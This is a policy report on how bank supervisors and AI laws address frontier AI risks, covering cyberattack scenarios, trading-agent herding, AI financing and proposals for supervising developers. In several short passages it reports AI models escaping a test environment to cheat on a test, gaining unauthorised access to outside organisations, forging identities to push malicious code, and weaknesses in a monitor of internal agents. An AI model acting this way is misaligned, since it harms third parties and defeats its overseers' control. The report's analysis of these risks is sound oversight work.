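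Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, took the warning to the G20 in a letter of 31 August. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes him as saying that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders". The letter covered investment risk as well as hacking. According to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*, Bailey warned that concentrated and intertwined investments in AI could lead to a correction.

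By October, American and European supervisors were questioning banks directly about advanced AI. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) write that three American regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months.

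Evidence now came from a reported attack as well as from tests. That month, CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

### Cyberattack

Much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same models. The Bank considered three indicative scenarios in July.

| Scenario | Attackers and defenders | Main danger to the financial system |
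|---|---|---|
| Best case | AI's attacking skills improve and spread slowly, and firms keep up | Outages caused by constant repairs, and dependence on a few AI suppliers |
| Alternative | AI improves but keeps important limits; large firms adapt, while smaller ones and some suppliers lag | One failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms |
| Worst case | AI improves fast, attackers get it quickly and firms fall behind | Attackers use the same flaw at several firms at once, or firms rush out untested repairs |

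Even in the best case, a bank must choose between more outages and more unrepaired flaws. Suppose it repairs 1,000 software flaws a month, and one repair in 1,000 causes an outage. If AI triples the number of flaws found and the bank keeps up, it has three outages a month instead of one, even if nobody attacks it. If it keeps repairing 1,000 a month, it has 24,000 unrepaired flaws after a year, and an attacker needs only one. The bank can avoid this choice only by making each repair safer, which takes better testing and usually newer systems.

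The Bank of England's first practical response was to get large firms talking to one another. Its *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a group, launched in July, of systemically important British deposit takers and the companies that run payment and settlement systems. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. Members share what they have learned from using frontier AI in their defences, and the Bank publishes the general findings, which add no regulatory expectations. This is useful because not every firm has access to the strongest models, but smaller banks get only the published findings and have the fewest specialists to act on them.

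The larger step is the Bank's plan to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. The Bank announced the plan in its November Financial Stability Report, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, much as the Bank's earlier cyber tests did for ordinary attacks. In December the authorities planned to rehearse their own coordination during several AI incidents at once. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

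In research by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile over the next two years. The figure combines "moderate" with "high" and measures what firms expect rather than harm they have suffered. But it suggests that supervisors won't have to spend years persuading banks that the risk is material, as the ECB had to with climate risk.

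In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation on managing cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027. The proposed guidance adds no new rules but explains how existing requirements on governance, resilience and suppliers apply to cyber risk. Separately from the consultation, the regulators published non-binding practices for dealing with AI-driven threats, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

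There is a decent case for this approach, because many banks have yet to meet existing standards. A new rule about Mythos would not make a bank much safer if it can't keep track of its old software. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores.

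But the Bank itself asked in July whether the current recovery standard was still good enough. One option was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm rebuilds a system from scratch in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service while the main system was down. Both would be expensive, and much of the benefit would go to other firms, so if the Bank decides that the sector needs them, guidance on existing rules may not be enough.

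### Herding by trading agents

Herding happens when many traders respond to the same news in the same way. Suppose 100 funds each hold £1bn of the same bond, and each lets an AI agent do its trading. When the price drops by 3%, a cautious agent sells £100m, a tenth of its fund's holding. If the agents differ and only 20 sell, the market has to absorb £2bn, and some of the other 80 may buy. If all 100 run on the same model and respond alike, they try to sell £10bn within minutes, which pushes the price down further and may lead them to sell again.

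No agent in this example has malfunctioned. Each fund could test its own agent, watch it sell £100m of bonds in a falling market and reasonably approve it. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in November that the harm could arise even where every system works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

This is still mostly a risk for the future. In July the Bank found that trading firms used their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk tasks. The fourth Bank and FCA survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), asked firms across the sector about agents. Some 80% of those that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that a person still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Another 22% had agents with conditional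 autonomy, while only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. (A firm can appear in more than one group.)

The main tool so far is simulation. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements put agents based on large language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market to see how they behave. Researchers can run the same crash many times with different mixes of models or different instructions for the agents, which nobody can do with a real market. But the results depend on those choices. A model that trades calmly in the simulation might not do so alongside a rival's model that the researchers did not include, and a newer version may also behave differently.

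Breeden suggested in April that the work could also explore how to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. That would be unusual for a central bank, because supervisors normally limit what traders may do without trying to change their motives. It might also be hard to do, since a fund that pays for an agent wants it to sell before everybody else does.

The Bank could go further with a system-wide exploratory scenario, in which banks, insurers and funds work through the same shock and the Bank studies how their responses interact. AI is an option for the next one, but Bloomberg's sources in the Claims Journal report said in October that the Bank had made no decision. Such an exercise would be better for studying herding than testing banks separately. However, it would rely on managers predicting what their agents would do, and the Bank lists the difficulty of anticipating AI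 outputs among the main challenges. It seems more promising to combine the two methods, using the simulations to model the agents' behaviour and having firms report their real holdings.

If customers let AI agents move their savings to whichever account pays the most, a bank could lose deposits overnight that it had expected to keep for years. A rumour could also lead many agents to withdraw deposits at the same time. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. The Committee also considers it unsettled who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad payment, and a bank may not be able to tell whom an agent represents.

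### Debt and share prices

AI can also hurt the financial system if AI companies earn less than investors expect. These companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. Much of that value depends on profits they have yet to earn.

They are also borrowing heavily. The Bank estimated in November that the hyperscalers (its term for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is around 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, gives a higher figure of about $450bn for the year by the start of October, but it covers AI debt in general.

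At the end of 2025, the five companies accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in dollars. The worry is how quickly that share is growing and what the money buys. Much of the debt lasts for more than ten years, but a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. The building backing a loan could then be worth much less than the lender assumed.

Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. If a chipmaker invests $10bn in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10bn of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

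Ordinary stress tests suit this channel well because a crash in AI shares reaches banks in much the same way as any other crash. The Bank's staff modelled a crash in which American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest companies pay on their debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from more expensive credit and just over a third from lower share prices. British banks had already withstood a 5% fall in output in the 2025 capital test, and the Bank judged that its earlier tests covered the AI scenario.

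That is reassuring about banks, but they are not the only lenders. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Private credit comes from funds, which a test of banks covers only indirectly. The Bank's current system-wide exercise covers private markets, and its scenario includes a fall in AI valuations. In the modelled crash, the markets for British and American government debt also kept working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure.

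In both exercises, the trouble starts when AI disappoints investors or something holds it back. The opposite case, in which AI succeeds quickly, gets less attention. AI developers may then repay their debts while the companies they displace do not. Something like this happened on a small scale early in 2026, when new AI products contributed to a fall in software shares. A bank with many loans to software companies would want to test for that too.

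### The American examiners' framework

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses the term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including software that screens payments for fraud, while AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human abilities. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC took the term from a recent executive order.

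The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category" because AI can create or amplify risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. The Basel Committee takes the same approach to climate change, which it treats as a risk driver. A year earlier, the OCC and the other agencies had used similar reasoning to withdraw their climate principles. But for AI, the OCC wrote down what examiners might look for, in sixteen components that range from privacy to recovery after a failure.

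Under the framework, a bank may rank each AI use by the harm a failure could do, how much authority the bank gives the system, and how closely people oversee it. The ranking does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

A bank might use the same frontier model for three jobs. The first is summarising meetings, where a mistake is a nuisance and somebody will probably notice it. The second is recommending whether to approve a mortgage. A mistake there has greater consequences, but a loan officer makes the decision and might catch it, provided that the officer does more than click "approve". The third is sending payments of up to $1m overnight with nobody watching. The bank would rank this use as the riskiest and might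 respond by lowering the limit, requiring a person to approve large payments or testing the system more often.

Ranking models by use makes sense for a bank, because it can control a model's permissions much more easily than its abilities. But the ranking is reliable only if those permissions are set correctly. If a carelessly set up account lets the model that summarises meetings also reach the payment system, the bank has put that model in the wrong tier. CBEST testers regularly find accounts with more access than they need.

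Looking at each use separately can also hide a shared weakness. The OCC says that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk or add up AI risk across the bank. Yet if the model in the example fails, all three jobs stop at once. An examiner could still catch this under the components on suppliers and operational resilience, but would have to think to connect them. Examining a single bank would not show how many others use the same model.

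The framework has very little legal force. It sets no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is also soft, for example that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the potential consequences grow. Guidance without legal force can still change banks' behaviour, as Levonian argues about the 2011 guidance on financial models. But the agencies addressed that guidance to banks, and examiners had more freedom to press banks to follow it.

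The OCC's August rule ties enforcement to material harm. In September, the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said he was limiting how many days examiners could spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). An examiner who finds a badly supervised AI agent that has not yet lost any money may have a good framework for describing the problem but little power to make the bank fix it.

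### Severe outcomes inside and outside these measures

Supervisors give mass cyberattack by far the most attention of the four severe outcomes that worry people most. The joint statement, the forum and the 2027 test all deal with it, but as a danger to finance. The Bank watches energy and telecoms because banks can't work without them, whereas an attack that shut hospitals but left payments running would barely affect the results of a financial stress test.

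Supervisors have also begun work on correlated failures of AI agents, at least in trading and payments. These exercises would not cover correlated failures of agents in food distribution unless the losses reached lenders.

None of these measures covers AI help with weapons, and no supervisor asked a bank or an AI developer whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In July the Bank noted that the progress behind AI's cyber skills would produce new capabilities in many other fields, but the applications it then discussed were payments and financial markets.

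Supervisors mentioned loss of human control only in passing. The Bank cited a May report on the most advanced agents inside AI companies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without permission, for instance by installing copies of themselves, though not robustly. Someone worried about losing control of AI would care most that the agents could plausibly do this at all, but the Bank cited the lack of robustness as evidence that models still struggled to work reliably and covertly and so had limits as hacking tools.

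The American regulators' question about whether banks can control autonomous systems is more relevant to frontier AI oversight, but it concerns the agents that banks themselves use. A bank could answer it well by giving each agent few permissions and a reliable off switch, and regulators would still learn nothing about an unreleased model inside a developer's own data centre.

In September, Bailey warned about the wider danger of self-improving models and said that society must keep control, according to *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026). He also called on governments to do more testing of frontier models before their public launch, as reported in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026). He asked governments because the Bank has no power to require developers to submit models for testing before release.

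## Laws and proposals that supervise AI developers directly

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had much of the power over AI models that the Bank of England lacks. It can require a developer to give it access to a model for testing and, as a last resort, take the model off the EU market. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. None of these laws depends on a bank losing money, so they can cover weapons and loss of human control as well as cyberattack.

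### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and falls just short. With 20 trillion tokens it takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

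Anyone with the training plan can check before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but the threshold is a rough guide to danger. As methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervision already works that way, since an examiner can look at anything important inside a licensed bank. But such a law might not cover a small company with one dangerous model.

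A developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes the duties in more detail and adds the risk that a model could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model.

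*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the law, and the Commission has told them to expect more questions.

### What the AI Office can do, and has done

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

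Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

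The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20bn in turnover could be fined up to €600m. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure. Under DORA, by contrast, an overseer of critical third parties can't fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations.

The Commission's known actions so far have all been requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests.

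Two incidents in the summer made the questions more urgent. OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

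The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The article also notes that legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act applies. One likely reason for the dispute is that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. If a court read that exemption broadly, the Commission would have little power over what developers do with unreleased models, where many researchers expect the worst risks to arise. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

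The unit in charge of evaluations had 36 people when its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, to raise the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The ECB faced a similar problem when it let banks judge their own climate risks, but it had examiners who could review every bank's assessment.

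### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on publication and incident reports. The table sets them beside the European rules.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over $10^{25}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Main duties above $500m in annual revenue | Main duties above $500m in annual revenue |
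| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Status | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

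SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also protect employees who report a danger.

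California also covers models that developers use internally. Large developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from these models, but the Office can't order the developers to change anything.

SB 53 makes the published framework binding to some extent, because the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow it. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less in the framework. The maximum penalty of $1m is small for a company with more than $500m in revenue, so the law depends heavily on embarrassment, much as climate disclosure does.

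New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $30m and a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the final law close to California's. Unlike California's, it creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor. Large developers will file statements with this office and pay for its work. The office can also write rules, so its role could eventually grow beyond collecting reports.

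Both state laws are vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could replace the laws with a national one. Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill includes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting 100 days could cost a developer $25m, far more than under either state law.

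### Government testers without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have relied on developers agreeing to give them access to unreleased models. Among the main government testers, only the EU's AI Office can compel developers to provide that access.

Voluntary testing can begin early and stay informal, and a developer may show a tester it trusts things that its lawyers would keep from a regulator. But the developer decides which model the institute sees and for how long. An institute that finds a serious danger can warn the developer and the government but can't stop a release.

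Testing carries its own risks. During one of the Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. CBEST tests also involve live systems, but they are carried out by human testers who stop when told to.

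### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Private evaluators have sometimes had deeper access than governments. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

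The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

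METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, that guess implies a pace of about 1.2 without AI's contribution. In informal polls, staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this is a different measure. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

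The access also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

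The public wording was true but understated the acceleration. A bank with a capital ratio of 8.03% can also truthfully say that it is above the 8% minimum, but its supervisor would want to see the calculation. Here the understatement could affect a safety decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

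Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report, but it kept the right to redact METR's findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This worry is reasonable, since competitors could use any faster training method that was published. But the redactions left the public to take METR's word for the main conclusion.

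Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other research before METR had reached a conclusion. METR did not get to try the unreleased models, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

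Bank examiners also keep most of what they see secret, so a public supervisor might not have told readers more. But unlike METR, it could have demanded the computing figures after Anthropic withdrew them and acted on the redacted evidence. A three-week exercise at OpenAI had a similar limit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

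### A supervisor modelled on bank supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills (2025) proposes giving public officials this kind of access by law. He defines supervision as wide powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to use it. A supervisor could read the evidence that a developer's own safety team relies on, question staff, and delay, change or reverse a release. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* presents this as a way to manage risks while leaving room for innovation.

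Later proposals that build on Wills's work would also make supervision continuous, with a standing team for each developer. Developers concentrate their safety tests around releases, but a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. It could help a thief steal its weights, for example, or tamper with the training of its successor. A team that receives regular reports and meets the staff every week has a better chance of noticing this than one that comes in only for releases.

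Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model run experiments on the next model. An examiner asks how the company would know if the unreleased model had altered the results, and nobody has a good answer. The examiner could order the company to stop the model from running these experiments until a separate monitoring system was working. A law based on incident reports would give officials no reason to step in, because no incident has occurred. The ECB likewise imposed its climate penalties before any loss.

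#### Resident examiners and capture

Some officials could work at the developer's offices full-time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the OCC has kept teams at the largest banks. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so being on site full-time is not essential.

The main objection is capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they supervise. They may hope for a job there or absorb the views of the people they meet every day. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to detect. Wills proposes rotating supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised. He also proposes that officials examine the same issue at several companies at once and that other bodies review their work.

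These remedies have drawbacks. An expert in AI safety may have only a few possible employers, so a long ban on working for them would deter many people from taking the job. Rotation also moves officials just as they are getting to know a company. Accepting these drawbacks still seems better than relying on voluntary evaluators, who have similar conflicts of interest and can lose their access.

#### Confidential access and theft

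A supervisor who can see a developer's weights and training methods is another target for thieves. If six governments each held a copy of the weights, an attacker would need to break into only the least secure one. The usual reply is that officials should examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies away.

Under the EU's rules, the Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, so that the developer can't see what the investigators are testing. But those logs might also have revealed an intruder using the investigators' account, so the Commission would need to keep a secure record of its own.

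#### Orders before harm, and the pace of AI

Another objection is that supervisors would be too slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A rule that takes two years to write could come several model generations too late.

Wills's approach partly addresses this, since officials with discretion can ask a new question without waiting for a new rule. Levonian makes the same case for bank supervision. But officials who can stop work before it causes harm can also stop harmless work, and their evidence will often be weak. A developer could lose months to an examiner's mistaken hunch. The law could limit this risk by requiring written reasons, making emergency orders expire after a few weeks and giving developers a fast appeal. The powers would also have to be in statute,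 because a new administration could drop guidance as easily as American agencies dropped their climate principles.

#### A levy and scarce expertise

In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Assigning 20 people to each of six frontier developers would take 120, more than three times the size of the AI Office's unit. If each person cost $500,000 a year including salary, equipment and support, the total would be $60m. A levy on the developers could cover this, and would take 0.06% of their combined revenue if that were $100bn.

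The OCC already gets most of its funding from bank fees. A supervisor may be lenient with the companies that fund it, particularly if they can switch to another supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished. A single supervisor funded by a compulsory levy would prevent companies from switching supervisors within a country.

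Money alone would not solve the shortage of expertise, because developers compete for the same specialists and can offer them shares in the company. A supervisor would probably need freedom from civil service pay limits, and it would still have to borrow people from testing institutes and private evaluators. Its task is easier than a bank supervisor's in one respect, because there are far fewer frontier developers than banks.

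#### Competition between countries

If one country delays its developers, developers elsewhere may catch up, and the delay may add little safety. This objection is probably the hardest to answer. A government can partly answer it by regulating access to its market, as the EU does when it applies its rules to American companies. A developer that wants European customers has to comply wherever it trains its models. But the threat of losing market access is weaker against a developer that stays out of Europe or keeps its best model for internal use.

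Common standards would help, as the Basel rules do for banks. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, whose name echoes the Financial Stability Board's. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement since the American midterm elections in November. The Basel Committee's retreat on climate disclosure shows that one powerful member can weaken what the others could agree on. An AI agreement would also have to cover China, which has its own frontier developers.

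### Insurance and reserves

Some researchers would require developers to show in advance that they could pay for the damage they cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes holding developers liable for harm from dangerous AI even when nobody can prove they were careless, and requiring them to carry insurance. An insurer that stood to lose billions would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for risky behaviour.

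The cost of insuring against moderate harms is manageable. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that causes $10bn of damage, the expected loss is $10m a year. An insurer would charge more than that, because it has to hold capital to cover a year in which an attack happens and knows little about how likely one is.

No insurer could cover a $1tn catastrophe, and a developer with $50bn in assets could pay for only 5% of it. Once the damages exceed the developer's assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose one $1tn catastrophe is likely for every 1,000 smaller incidents of the same kind. If courts added $1bn to the damages for each smaller incident, developers would together expect to pay the full $1tn. This works only if smaller incidents come first and courts can estimate the ratio, and neither is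 certain.

A reserve would work more like bank capital. The developer would set aside money that it could use only to pay for harm, and a regulator could raise the amount as the developer's models became more dangerous. As with a capital charge for climate risk, the regulator would have little evidence for choosing the amount. Supporters can fairly argue that, for cyberattacks and other losses that somebody could repay, even a rough charge is better than the current charge of zero. But the money would be of no use if people permanently lost control of AI.

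The American nuclear industry extends its insurance by pooling contributions from reactor owners. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner buys $500m of private cover. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, with a cap of more than $150m per reactor, which brings total cover to about $16bn. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Cristian Trout has argued that the AI industry could borrow from this model.

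There are more than 90 American reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. Six developers would each have to contribute about $2.7bn to raise the same $16bn. They might also need the money at the same time if their models shared a flaw.

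## Which severe AI risks fit inside bank supervision and which do not

Pooled insurance and bank capital both pay for damage after it happens. How much they help depends on the kind of damage, as is true of most of the tools that supervisors have tried on climate change and cyberattack. Frontier AI poses some dangers that these tools handle well and others that they barely affect.

### Climate, cyber and frontier AI compared

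| | Climate change | Cyberattack on banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Mostly households, governments and later generations | Mostly the bank and its customers, with some spillover to other firms | The bank in a break-in or outage; mostly the public in a weapons attack or loss of control |
| Supervisor's power over the source | None over polluters | None over attackers, but strong powers over the bank's defences | None over training; some over a designated supplier's service to banks |
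| Time horizon | Decades for most warming, under a year for a flood | Hours to months | Months for cyberattack; unknown for loss of control |
| Available data | Long weather records, little on loan defaults | Many ordinary incidents, no systemic one | Laboratory tests and a few recent incidents |
| Can supervisors repeat a test? | They can rerun a scenario, but not check it against events for years | Yes, on live systems | Yes, but the next version of a model may give different results |
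| Does capital help? | Yes, against loan losses | Very little | Yes, against loan losses; not against weapons or loss of control |
| Durability of the legal basis | Binding decisions in the euro area, expectations in the UK, withdrawn guidance in the US | Statute in the EU, and part of supervisors' core duty elsewhere | Existing duties for banks; new and contested laws for developers |

An AI-assisted break-in at a bank resembles an ordinary cyberattack in nearly every row. AI help in making a biological weapon is more like climate change, because outsiders bear most of the loss and a bank supervisor has no power over the source. The risk is also harder to estimate than climate risk, since researchers have long weather records but no record of AI-assisted pandemics. An AI model, unlike a loan book, may also behave differently when someone tests it.

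### Habits that carried over

Supervisors treated climate change, cyberattacks and AI as drivers of the risks they already supervised, and they are now doing the same with wars and sanctions. *What climate risk management can teach banks about geopolitical risk* (Menegat and Smoleńska, 2025) recommends reusing the scenario analysis and governance requirements that supervisors developed for climate change. The ECB planned a stress test on geopolitical risk for 2026. Treating new threats this way lets officials start without a new law, but it leaves out harm that never reaches a bank.

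Supervisors also preferred to learn about a risk before they required much of banks. The Bank of England (2023) accepted that its capital rules might not fully capture climate risk. But it changed neither the rules' time horizons nor the capital that banks hold against carbon-heavy energy, according to Linklaters' *Bank of England update on climate change and prudential thinking*. On AI, the Bank began in 2023 with principles for managing financial models, which apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, as Breeden told the Treasury Committee. Learning first is sensible when early mistakes do little harm and the supervisor can try again, but it is much harder to defend when the first occurrence could do permanent harm.

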